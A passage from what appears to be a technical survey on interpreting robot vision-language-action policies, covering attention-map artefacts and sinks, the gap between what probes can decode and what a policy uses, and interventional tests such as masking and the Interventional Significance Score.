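| Encoder | Place in image: ordinary token | Place in image: high-norm token | Image class: ordinary token | Image class: high-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45% | 8% | 50% | 68% |
| DINOv2, small | 28% | 19% | 56% | 57% |
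| OpenCLIP, base | 7% | 8% | 59% | 69% |
| DeiT3, medium | 8% | 7% | 69% | 79% |
| Swin, small | 19% | 13% | 74% | 76% |
| PVT, b2 | 38% | 100% | 69% | 64% |

The original pattern is clearest in the giant DINOv2 model. In OpenCLIP and DeiT3 (an encoder trained on labelled photographs), high-norm tokens are better for classification than other tokens, but the probe can hardly locate either kind. PVT, which like Swin processes images at several resolutions, reverses the pattern. The small DINOv2 model has no real outliers, so its "high-norm" tokens are the top 2% of an ordinary range, which explains why they are no better for classification than the rest.

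The reassessment also found high-norm tokens in small encoders, so choosing a small model does not guarantee clean maps. In the large DINOv2 model, but not the giant one, some patches received very high attention without having a large norm, so checking norms is not enough to rule out artefacts in an attention map. Registers removed the artefacts from DINOv2, the only model family in the study released both with and without registers.

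### Attention weight is not contribution

Even without artefacts, the weight on a patch does not measure the patch's effect on the action. Consider a single attention head in the last layer, and suppose its output goes straight to a linear policy head with weights $w$. The action is then

$$a = w\cdot\sum_j \alpha_j v_j = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(w\cdot v_j)$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of patch $j$. The heatmap shows only $\alpha_j$. Suppose the table's patches have a total weight of 0.6 and $w\cdot v_j = 0.1$, while the cup's have a total weight of 0.05 and $w\cdot v_j = 4$. The table then adds 0.06 to the action and the cup adds 0.20, although the table is much brighter on the map. A second policy with the same encoder but a different $w$ could reverse this without changing the map at all.

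Contribution is not the same as reliance either. If the table's patches add 0.06 whatever the tablecloth, a new tablecloth leaves the action unchanged.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the norm of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) points out that a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. *Contribution Weights* (2026) adds that direction matters, because value vectors can reinforce or cancel each other. If two patches each have a weight of 0.4 and exactly opposite value vectors, they cancel, and a third patch with a weight of 0.2 determines the whole output.

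A real encoder has many layers, and each adds its result to what the token already contains. Information about the table can enter the class token in the fifth layer and remain there even if the class token doesn't attend to the table in the last layer. By the last layer, each patch token also contains information from other patches.

Attention weights can still be informative. In *VAttnPO*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a model that answers questions about images and ranked the words in its responses by how much attention each gave to the image region most relevant to the correct answer. Hiding the highest-ranked words from the rest of the response lowered the probability of the model's original answer more than hiding random words or words in similar positions. This intervention was needed to establish that attention was related to the model's behaviour.

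### Attention sinks

Softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to one, even if none of the other tokens contains useful information. A common explanation for very bright patches is that the spare weight collects on a few tokens, known as attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) defines a sink as a token that both receives very high attention and carries little relevant information.

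A sink can affect the output even if its value vector is zero, because it takes weight from the other tokens. If it takes 90% of the weight, the other tokens contribute only a tenth of what they would without it. If a change to the image removed the sink, their contribution could grow tenfold.

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for sinks in ten vision-language models, counting an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times the average attention and lay outside the object in question. In one model, about four such tokens per image received 66% of the attention given to the image. The researchers then edited the sinks' keys so that they no longer attracted attention. In four models, most of this attention moved to a sink in the text. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but the maps changed a great deal.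 In one of the models, the brightest patch was never on the right object before the edit and was there 72% of the time afterwards.

In the Gemma-4 models, by contrast, the sinks had values of ordinary size and dominated the output of their layers, so the models used them. A bright patch in a heatmap can therefore be important in one model and nearly irrelevant in another.

Sinks in a VLA's map can come from either the vision encoder or the language model. Zhang and colleagues compared two models with the same vision encoder but different language models, and sinks received 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely ignores the encoder's high-norm tokens and has sinks of its own. Adding registers to the encoder may therefore do little to improve the VLA's maps.

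In one robot policy, however, the attention pattern came from the encoder. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) mapped the action tokens' attention to images from three cameras to understand the robot's failures in a simulator. The same few cells received high attention in every frame, whatever the cameras showed, and the average maps from different episodes correlated at 0.97. Twelve cells received 32% of the attention to the images. The cause was a handful of position embeddings in the pretrained encoder with very large norms, up to 313 compared with an average of 22.

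Adding registers did not solve the problem at first, because the policy kept using the old cells. The team then copied the position embeddings of the brightest cells into the registers and replaced the originals with the average of their neighbours. After further training, the maps followed the objects and grippers. The team has no evidence that this made the robot more successful. The original policy had nearly useless maps, yet it came from the entry that won the previous year's competition, so an uninformative map does not imply a bad policy.

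Researchers can also label a token a sink too readily. In π0.5, the first and last tokens of each planned action sequence receive a lot of attention, and earlier researchers called them sinks. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) intervened on these tokens and found that their values had some effect, although success depended much more on the tokens in between. The token that did behave like a sink was the marker at the start of the model's input.

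### A driving policy and the sky

*Discrete-WAM* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a driving policy that predicts 40 future action tokens from camera images. Its developers made a heatmap by averaging the action tokens' attention over all 18 layers and 16 heads. The heatmap was bright on lanes, vehicles and traffic signs, but also on the sky, which stayed bright in each of the four layers they examined separately.

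To test whether the policy needed the sky, they masked the top third of the front camera's image, which is roughly where the sky appears. Attention moved to the road, vehicles and signs. They also tried the reverse, keeping only the top third:

| Front camera image | Average trajectory error |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.770 m |
| Top third masked | 0.772 m |
| Only the top third kept | 0.780 m |

The developers conclude that the sky serves mainly as an attention sink or an improvised register, and that its brightness in the heatmap is not direct evidence that the policy uses the sky to drive. They add that the sky may provide weak clues about lighting, weather or the horizon.

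Masking the sky increased the error by only 2 mm, which fits this reading. But masking everything else, including most of the road, increased it by only 10 mm. By the same reasoning, the policy would hardly need the rest of the front image either. The policy also receives the car's current motion and navigation commands, which may be enough to predict most ordinary driving, so average error is a weak test of what the policy uses in the image. An average can also obscure the effect on a few scenes where the top third contains something vital, such as a traffic light. Because the error measures distance from the expert's path, the planned path could also change without the error changing much.

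### When the map and the behaviour agree

In a grocery-packing experiment, the attention maps matched what the robot did. Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, trained two versions of π0.5 to pack nine items into two boxes with a two-armed robot. They trained one on standard demonstrations and the other on demonstrations in which a second person kept disturbing the scene, for example by taking out packed items, while the operator carried on.

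The maps show attention from the item's name in the instruction to the image from a wrist camera. When the instruction was to pack a stuffed yak, the standard policy's attention was spread over the image, and the robot packed a bag of chips instead. It made this mistake in 11 of 20 trials. On the same camera frame, the other policy's attention was concentrated on the yak, and the robot packed the yak. In 3 of 20 trials, that policy packed an item the instruction had not named.

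Both policies then trained further on their own successful attempts. The standard policy still knocked over or dropped the hand soap in 12 of 20 trials, and in 6 of those it then packed the gum, which the instruction had not named. In the example shown, its attention from the words "hand soap" fell inside the small box. The other policy's attention fell on the soap, and that policy no longer packed any wrong items.

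Kshitiz and colleagues present this as evidence that the standard policy relied on spurious features of the scene. The trial counts are good evidence that the policy often ignored the instruction. The maps are much weaker evidence about why, since they come from single frames of selected runs, and Kshitiz and colleagues do not say which layers and heads the maps include. A diffuse map also does not identify the feature that led the robot to the chips. Moving or removing the bag would have tested whether its position was responsible.

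These attention maps could differ between the policies because training had changed both the image encoder and the language model. A shared frozen encoder would produce the same map for every policy given the same image.

### Checks to run before trusting a map

Several inexpensive checks can catch most of these problems:

1. Record which token, layers and heads the map comes from, and confirm that the token's output reaches the policy head. Use images of the size that the policy receives.
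2. Average the maps over many unrelated images. Cells that stay bright regardless of the scene probably reflect position, as in Larchenko and colleagues' policy. Use the same colour scale for all the maps being compared, and report the share of attention that the brightest few cells take.
3. Plot the norms of the patch tokens next to the map. A bright patch with a very large norm may hold information about the whole image. An ordinary norm does not rule out an artefact.
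4. Move the object and leave everything else in place. If the map reflects the object, the bright area should move with it.
5. For a VLA, keep the image and change the instruction. *SAGE* (2026) found that the early and final layers of a vision-language model gave nearly the same map for different prompts, while the middle layers responded to the change. An average over all layers can hide this response.
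6. If attention to some region seems to separate successes from failures, repeat the comparison with the patches shuffled. Zheng and colleagues compared the attention in each response with a reference map based on the correct answer. Attention in wrong responses was further from the reference on average, but this difference almost vanished when they shuffled the reference map's patches. The result therefore depended on where the attention fell, and not only on how concentrated it was.

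## If a probe can read a feature, does the policy use it?

A probe's score depends only on the embeddings and the labels. If a policy has a frozen encoder and fixed pooling, the policy head therefore has no effect on the score.

Take the cup and bowl example, in which the embedding $(c, 3b)$ gives the positions of the cup and the bowl, and put two different heads on it. Head A has the weights (1, 0), so its action is $c$. Head B is the one that gradient descent found, with the action $0.1c + 0.9b$. Both reproduce every demonstration exactly. If we fit probes to images in which the cup and bowl vary independently, we get the same probes for both policies:

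| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score for the cup's position ($R^2$) | 1 | 1 |
| Probe score for the bowl's position ($R^2$) | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the reach if only the bowl moves 10 cm | 0 cm | 9 cm |
| Change in the reach if only the cup moves 10 cm | 10 cm | 1 cm |

We could learn more about the encoder with more images, a nonlinear probe or a control task, but we would learn nothing about how the heads differ. A trained pooling layer helps only partly: policies with different pooling weights have different embeddings, so their probe scores can differ, but the probe still examines the embedding before it reaches the head.

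### Probing the head's own layers

Policy training shapes the head's hidden layers, so probes there can give different results for two policies. They can also help rule out reliance on a feature. If every route from the image to the action passes through a layer that contains no information about the bowl, the action cannot depend on the bowl.

But a hidden layer can contain information that the policy does not use. Suppose a head has two hidden units, $h_1 = c + b$ and $h_2 = c - b$, and its output is

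$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_2 = c$$

A probe recovers the bowl's position exactly as $b = (h_1 - h_2)/2$. Both units respond to the bowl and affect the action, but the bowl's effects through them cancel. The squared error depends only on the final action, so it does not directly penalize encoding the bowl's position in this layer.

A probe can also be applied to the policy's final output, the action. When the positions of the cup and bowl vary independently, head A's action explains none of the variation in the bowl's position and head B's explains 99%. This separates the two policies, but only because the probe is now testing behaviour. It also requires images with this independent variation, because on the original demonstrations, where $b = c$, both actions predict the bowl's position perfectly.

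### When the scene overrides the instruction

Experiments on large robot policies show the same gap between what a probe can read and what the policy does. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. World-action models learn both to act and to predict how the scene will change.

The original instruction told the robot to put a certain object in a basket. The researchers changed it to name another visible object within reach, leaving everything else as it was. They then recorded which object the robot clearly tried to pick up, and whether it completed the task with that object:

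| Policy and setting | Tried for the named object | Completed with it | Tried for the original object | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
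| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The robots could handle the other objects, at least in simulation, where the training data included all of them. The policies also made some use of language. In LIBERO-Goal, a set of tasks in which the scene does not reveal the goal, replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced success from 97–98% to 4–12%. In LIBERO-Object, where the scene usually reveals the goal, success with a random sentence was still 49–87%.

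The linear probes for the scene and the named object used the average of the instruction tokens at each layer of the two VLAs. Both were almost perfectly accurate in simulation and on the real robot, before and after fine-tuning. The probes could therefore read the scene and the named object equally well from the policy's internal states, but the robot nearly always went for the object that belonged with the scene. The probe scores did not indicate which of the two would determine the robot's choice.

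The named object was easy to decode from the instruction tokens, because those tokens come from the words themselves. Some trace of the word "milk" was enough for the probe to recognise it in a new scene. The result for the scene is more surprising, because information about the scene had to reach the instruction tokens from elsewhere in the input.

Two further analyses examined why the named object had so little influence. The first measured how much each type of input contributed to the action tokens, using the size of the attention-weighted value vectors instead of the attention weights alone. For π0.5, instruction tokens supplied 26–28% of the total on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and about 2% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. For GR00T N1.7, the shares were 18–23%, 13.5% and about 12%. A quarter is not negligible, and these shares do not show how much of the contribution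 distinguishes one object from another.

The second analysis compared the instruction tokens before and after fine-tuning. It broke them down into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain:

$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{\text{scene and target}} - R^2_{\text{target}}$$

For example, if the scene and the named object together explain 90% of a component's variation, and the named object alone explains 20%, the scene's unique share is 70%. The named object's unique share is calculated the same way. From the second layer on, fine-tuning increased the scene's share and reduced the named object's share in all 12 components. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that this shift caused the failures.

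Probe scores barely change under such a shift. In the cup and bowl example, a probe reads the bowl's position perfectly from $sb$ whether $s$ is 3 or 0.3, because it can adjust its own weight to compensate. The policy's reliance on the bowl, however, rises steeply with $s$.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) report a similar gap. They gave five VLAs correct, empty, negated and otherwise altered instructions. Linear probes on the late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 trials when told not to.

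These studies concern scene cues that override language, which is different from reliance on a background region. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, a "scene" is a whole arrangement of objects, including the original target. The experiments do not show whether the policies recognised it from the table, the surrounding objects or the target's usual position. Finding out would require changing these separately. The findings are still relevant to backgrounds, because a probe can accurately read a tablecloth's pattern whether the policy follows the pattern or ignores it.

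### Readable but too weak

Information may influence an action without controlling it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Linear Decodability* that a stronger learned preference for another object outweighs the instruction.

One study compared a world-action model that usually ignored new instructions with a version fine-tuned on demonstrations of different tasks in identical scenes. Fine-tuning raised success in new scenes from 11% to 48%. A linear probe on the image patches, rather than the words, predicted whether each object patch belonged to the object named in the instruction. Averaged over layers, its accuracy was 51.5% in the original model (chance is 50%) and 77.5% in the fine-tuned one. Instructions with higher probe accuracy also tended to have higher success rates.

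This may explain why Jiang and colleagues' probes were so accurate in policies that failed. A probe on the instruction tokens can succeed by recognising a word, whereas a probe on the patches can succeed only if the policy has connected the word with an object in the image. But the two studies probed different models, so this explanation is untested.

To isolate the instruction's effect, Ji and colleagues ran the model on the same image with two instructions, one naming object A and the other object B. Let $x_{j,i}$ be the internal state at object $i$'s patches when the instruction names object $j$. The instruction signal is then

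$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x_{A,A} - x_{A,B}) - (x_{B,A} - x_{B,B})\big]$$

Anything that stays the same under both instructions, such as the objects' appearance, cancels out. In one layer, the average instruction signal had a length of 3.4, compared with 26.1 for the average instruction-independent difference between the objects, which includes the learned preference.

Adding 32 times the instruction signal to the named object's patches raised success from 3.8% to 53.0%, with no further training. Shifting the learned preference towards the named object raised it to 50.8%. Later layers can therefore respond to the signal. But a boost this large does not show that the signal had much effect at its natural strength, and it may push the internal states far outside their usual range.

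Grant and colleagues found a similar response in π0.5. They replaced the instruction with filler words and added a single direction, calculated from the true instruction, to an early layer. The robot then completed the intended task in 113 of 150 trials, compared with 6 of 150 for a random direction of the same size. The edit worked at layers 2 and 5, but an earlier attempt at layers 9 and 13 had failed, even though a probe for the goal was most accurate at layer 13. Because the filler named no other task, the experiment did not test whether the added direction could override a competing instruction.

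Ji and colleagues also trained models to make the named object easier to read from the patches. During training, small linear layers had to locate that object under various instructions, and the researchers removed these layers before testing. In one model, success at following new instructions rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. The instruction signal grew from 3.4 to 14.1, while its direction changed little. This suggests that readability and use can increase together, although the training also supplied new information about which object each instruction referred to.

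Making information easier to read at some point in a network does not guarantee that the network uses it there. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, studied a vision-language model with a frozen image encoder. They trained five versions to produce extra internal vectors before answering a question, mostly by making those vectors match the features of relevant image regions. Replacing the vectors with zeros, noise or vectors from another question changed accuracy by at most about four percentage points. The versions whose vectors matched the image features best gave the least accurate answers.

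### Removing what the probe found

A natural way to test whether a policy uses a feature is to delete the direction that the probe found and see whether the action changes. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the edited embedding is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

This works in the cup and bowl example if the objects vary independently when we fit the probe. The bowl probe then uses only the second number, so deleting its direction turns $(c, 3b)$ into $(c, 0)$. Head A's action stays the same, and head B's changes from $0.1c + 0.9b$ to $0.1c$.

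The test can go wrong if we fit the probe to the original demonstrations. The bowl probe then has weights (0.1, 0.3), and every training embedding $(c, 3c)$ lies along that direction. Deleting that direction leaves (0, 0), so head A always reaches for the middle of the table. Head A would then seem to depend on the bowl, even though it never used it.

The opposite error arises when an embedding contains the same information more than once. Suppose two numbers record the bowl's position, with typical errors of 1% and 10% of the position's standard deviation. A linear probe gives the more accurate number 100 times as much weight. If the head uses the less accurate number, moving the bowl by 10 cm still shifts the reach by 9.9 cm after the probe's direction is deleted. A new probe fitted to the edited embeddings has an $R^2$ of 0.99.

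Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found this kind of redundancy in small networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, combining permutations, and counting open brackets. Five network designs, trained four times on each task, gave 60 networks. In 58 of them, after one probe direction was removed, a new probe was almost as accurate as the original. On the first two tasks, removing the direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, so it would be easy to conclude that they did not use the information.

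A more thorough method removes one direction, fits a new probe, removes that probe's direction, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang repeated this up to 100 times on the same two tasks, in layers with 128 dimensions, and found that the information that had seemed unused was essential to the tasks. For nine of the ten combinations of task and network design, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%.

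This method has limits too:

- **Damage from the removal itself.** On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions cost the networks between 31% and 64% of their accuracy above chance. A comparison with random directions is therefore essential.
- **Incomplete removal.** Jiang also tested pretrained language models with 768 dimensions per token, as many as in a Base-size image embedding. Even after removing 256 directions, new probes had reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs.
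- **Nonlinear information.** In one network, the probe fell to chance after 23 removals, yet the network still performed as well as before. The information may have survived in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

None of these networks controlled a robot, but Grant and colleagues found signs of redundancy in VLAs. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal states into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Removing a single feature had no effect on the robot's success in 28% to 92% of their tests, depending on the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that unchanged behaviour does not prove that a network did not use the information, because redundant copies or other pathways may preserve the behaviour.

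A probe's direction can also mix features the network uses with features it does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that predicts whether a language model is processing a true statement. The features that mattered most to the probe overlapped by about 12% with those that mattered most to the model's answers. Removing features in the overlap changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features.

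### What probes are still good for

Probes can limit what a head could possibly do. Suppose the brightness of the room, $v$, varies independently of everything else. For any linear head with action $a$,

$$\text{corr}(a, v)^2 \le R^2_{\text{probe}}$$

because the best linear probe is, by definition, the linear combination of the embedding's numbers that predicts $v$ most accurately. If the probe scores 0.04 with ample data, brightness can explain at most 4% of the variation in any linear head's action, provided that the relationship between them is linear. Ruling out more for a nonlinear head requires a probe at least as flexible as the head. The probe must also receive everything that the head receives, including the patch tokens if the head uses them.

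A high score gives a guarantee in the other direction, which Zhang and colleagues use in *Cosine Misleads*. If $H(v)$ is the entropy of a property and CE is the probe's cross-entropy on new images, then

$$I(z; v) \ge H(v) - \text{CE}$$

Four equally common table textures have an entropy of 2 bits. If the probe's cross-entropy is 0.5 bits, the embedding contains at least 1.5 bits of information about the texture. A suitable policy head could therefore use that information, whether or not the current head does.

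Probes are useful for comparing encoders before anyone trains a policy. If the table's texture is easy to read from one encoder's embeddings, but neither linear nor nonlinear probes can find it in another's, a policy head trained on the second encoder has less opportunity to rely on texture. The cup's position must still be readable from the second encoder's embeddings. Otherwise, that encoder may also have lost information the task requires.

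Probes can also help researchers decide what to test on the robot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends probing mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal experiments. Researchers can probe stored images for dozens of factors without running any robot trials. If a probe reads camera position well but lighting poorly, moving the camera is a sensible first experiment, though lighting may still affect the policy.

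A probe may not track the intended property, so this is worth checking before relying on its result. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) gives the example of a probe for the height of whichever object the instruction names. If every training instruction names the red mug, the probe may track the mug's height regardless of the instruction. Changing the instruction to name the blue bowl, with the image unchanged, shows whether the probe's output switches to the bowl's height.

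For some purposes, it does not matter whether the policy uses the information. A probe that detects an unfamiliar tablecloth could alert an operator even if the policy ignores tablecloths. The probe would then be monitoring the robot's surroundings, and an alarm alone would not mean that the robot was about to fail.

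## How can reliance on an image region be tested directly?

We can test reliance directly from its definition by changing one factor, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how much the action changes. Moving only the bowl in the cup and bowl example is such a test. It requires only the policy's input images and output actions, not its weights.

Everything except the image region must be the same in both runs, including the instruction and the joint readings. Many policies also generate their actions from random noise, so they can give different actions for the same image. Researchers therefore reuse the same noise or average over many runs.

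Researchers can measure the effect of an edit in several ways. The change in a single action is precise and can be computed from stored images, but a small change may do no harm. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, instead measure how much an edit increases the policy's error relative to the expert's action. This measure can miss reliance, because an edit that moves the reach from 1 cm too far left to 1 cm too far right leaves the error unchanged. Success over whole episodes matters most in practice, but it takes many trials to estimate, and a small early change can alter every later image.

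### What each kind of change leaves uncontrolled

Researchers can change the physical scene, edit the image or alter the network's internal states. Each option leaves something uncontrolled:

| Change | What it tests | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| New tablecloth or backdrop | Reliance on the background's appearance | Reflected light, contrast with the objects, novelty of the pattern |
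| Added or moved object | Whether the object misleads the policy | New shadows, blocked views or paths |
| Blurred or masked region | Reliance on what the edit removes | Unnatural look of the edited image |
| Replaced internal state | Whether information at one point in the network affects the action | Copies of the information elsewhere, combinations of states that no real image produces |

Physically changing the scene gives the policy a real photograph, but it rarely changes only one visual property. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tests policies with a new tablecloth, a new backdrop, both together, and colourful papers scattered on the table. Each scene has a single target object, named in the instruction, so choosing the wrong object cannot explain a failure. But the scattered papers add edges and shapes as well as colours,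 so a failure with them would not show which of these was responsible.

Editing the image allows finer control. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) masked the target object, the gripper, the robot or the background during simulated episodes, filling the masked area with background, black or a mosaic. Painting background over the target object lowered π0.5's average success by 76 points, as expected, since the robot could no longer see what to pick up. For OpenVLA, an earlier VLA, masking the robot lowered success more (69 points) than masking the object (48 points). Masking the background lowered average success for every model, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the policies use the layout of the scene. The masked images may also have lowered success simply because they looked unusual.

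The same researchers blocked attention inside the networks. When π0.5's action tokens could not attend to the image, average success on four LIBERO suites fell from 97% to 1%. Blocking all the text lowered it to 83%, but blocking only the words of the instruction lowered it by only 1.3 points. Most of the drop from blocking text therefore came from other tokens, such as the marker at the start of the input. These tokens have no meaning of their own, but they may act as attention sinks or gather information from the rest of the input. Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures caused by blocking attention with natural failures in unfamiliar conditions.

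### The edited image is itself unfamiliar

The main objection to masking is that the network was never trained on images with holes in them. The mask removes information but also adds an unfamiliar shape, and either could change the output.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem in image classifiers. When the researchers blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. It was wrong whether they removed the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection. Across many images, its predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had little to do with the original picture.

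This also made explanations of the network unreliable. LIME, a popular explanation method, hides parts of an image and ranks them by their effect on the prediction. When Jain and colleagues removed the regions that LIME ranked highest, ResNet-50's predictions changed about as quickly as when they removed regions at random.

A robot policy could have the same weakness. If any black rectangle disturbs its encoder, masking the table will change the action even if the policy does not use the table. A basic control is to mask a region of the same size elsewhere, such as on a distant wall, and compare the two effects.

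For vision transformers, Jain and colleagues recommend deleting the patch tokens before they enter the network, so that it doesn't process black squares in their place. Their transformer usually kept its original prediction or gave a related one, even with much of the image missing. The method works for a robot policy if its pooling step accepts any number of tokens, but not if its head expects a complete grid.

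They also trained networks on images with half the patches missing, which greatly reduced the problem for ResNets. A network trained this way is easier to test, but the results may not apply to a policy already trained on complete images.

Blurring a region avoids adding black shapes to the image and preserves the region's average colour and brightness, so it can miss a policy's reliance on either. A blurred red tablecloth is still red, and a blurred bowl may still show where the bowl is. If blurring a region has no effect, the policy may still rely on information that the blur preserved.

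Another option is to replace a token or feature with its average over the training data. In the cup and bowl example, suppose the bowl's average position is the middle of the table, where $b = 0$. Replacing the bowl feature with its average changes the action from $0.1c + 0.9b$ to $0.1c$. In a scene where $c$ and $b$ are both 10 cm, the reach falls from 10 cm to 1 cm. If both are zero, the reach doesn't change, so the test needs many scenes. An average token may also be unlike any real one, just as the average of a striped and a plain tablecloth matches neither tablecloth.

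Comparing regions can also help. Zhu and colleagues blur several regions of the same camera view and convert the effects into relative scores, which reduces the influence of disturbance common to all the blurs. But the disturbance may differ between regions, because blurring a detailed region changes the image more than blurring a bare wall.

The most natural-looking edits use inpainting, which replaces an object with plausible background. But even a flawless edit can create an unfamiliar scene, such as a table without the object that every demonstration contained. Recombining familiar elements is often better. For example, Xing and colleagues swapped the cameras for two tasks, so only the pairing of camera and task was new.

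The objection matters most when researchers want to know which feature a policy relies on. If they only want to know whether a robot will still work with a new tablecloth, the tablecloth's unfamiliarity is part of what they need to test.

### The Interventional Significance Score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, combine many random masks into one map. Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) estimates how much the action changes when each part of the image loses its detail. The calculation for one moment in an episode has five steps:

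1. Run the policy on the original image $x$ and record the action.
2. Lay a 7 by 7 grid over the image and decide at random which cells stay sharp, each with probability $p$. Smoothly enlarging this grid to the size of the image gives a mask $m$.
3. Fill the remaining cells from a blurred copy of the image.
4. Run the policy on this mixture $\tilde{x}$ and square the distance between the new action and the original one.
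5. Repeat with $N$ masks. For each point in the image, add up the squared changes from the masks that blurred it, and divide by the expected number of such masks.

For image point $i$, the score is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(1-m_i^{(k)}\big)\,\big\|\pi(\tilde{x}^{(k)})-\pi(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Zhang and colleagues used 100 masks and $p = 0.3$. In the formula, $p$ is the chance that a cell stays sharp, so each mask blurs about 70% of the image. Elsewhere they call $p$ the masking ratio, which would mean that only 30% is blurred. They chose these settings for disturbing the actions least, but that doesn't show that the resulting maps are the most accurate.

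A region can score high without having any effect of its own. Suppose blurring the cup always changes the action by 4 units, and blurring the wall never changes it. The squared change is 16 whenever a mask blurs the cup, so the cup's expected score is 16. But 70% of the masks that blur the wall also blur the cup, so the wall's expected score is 11.2. Subtracting the average squared change over all masks, also 11.2, would leave 4.8 for the cup and 0 for the wall. Zhang and colleagues omit this step because it does not affect the ranking of regions, but a colour map of the raw scores can still make the wall look important.

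In their theoretical definition, they replace tokens with their averages and measure the change in the policy's whole distribution of actions by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The practical method uses blurring and squared distance instead. If the policy's actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread $\sigma$ and means $\mu$ and $\mu'$ before and after the edit, the two measures are proportional:

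$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|\mu - \mu'\|_2^2$$

This no longer holds when several actions are good. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a harmless edit might switch its choice from left to right and produce a very large score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### From the map to a measure of background reliance

To summarise a map in one number, Zhang and colleagues divide the image into three kinds of region. The first contains the robot, and the second contains the objects and surfaces that the task requires. Everything else, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects, counts as nuisance. If $H_k$ is the top $k$% of the map and $\Omega_{\text{nuis}}$ is the nuisance region, the Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the average over images of

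$$\frac{|H_k \cap \Omega_{\text{nuis}}|}{|H_k|}$$

An NMR of 0 means the most influential parts of the image all belong to the robot or the task. But because the tabletop counts as a task surface, a policy could rely heavily on the tablecloth's pattern and still have a low NMR.

π0.5 was fine-tuned on 18 simulated tasks and tested on those tasks and 23 new ones. Each task had 25 trials for each of five random seeds, which gave 205 pairs of NMR and success rate, one for each task and seed. With a cut-off of $k = 10$, the correlation was −0.77, so success tended to be lower on tasks where nuisance regions had more influence.

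This result comes from only one model. Zhang and colleagues also tried five cut-offs and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation, although the others were apparently only slightly weaker. The 205 points are not independent, because they come from 41 tasks and success on most tasks barely varied between seeds. If we treat the result as coming from 41 independent points, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.87 to −0.61, which is still clearly negative.

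A more serious problem is that the tasks differ in difficulty. The policy always succeeded at taking meat off a grill and never at putting a ring on a peg, although it had trained on both. Tasks with small objects may be harder, and more of the image counts as nuisance in those tasks. A random map would have an average NMR equal to the nuisance region's share of the image, so object size alone could produce some negative correlation. Comparing several policies on the same task would remove this problem.

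To check the maps, the researchers altered the nuisance regions in 1,000 episodes by changing their texture, warping them or blurring patches. They then tested whether larger changes in the action came with larger changes in the map. Across the three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention scores.

ISS has an advantage in this test because it already uses the policy's actions. The attention scores came from the image encoder alone, so the result does not show that ISS would do better than a map of the action tokens' attention. One of the alterations also used the same kind of random blurred grid as ISS.

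ISS is much slower than reading attention weights. A map with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single run of the policy. The robot needed a new plan every 0.4 seconds, so the method suits recorded episodes better than live monitoring.

### Which object misleads the policy, and when?

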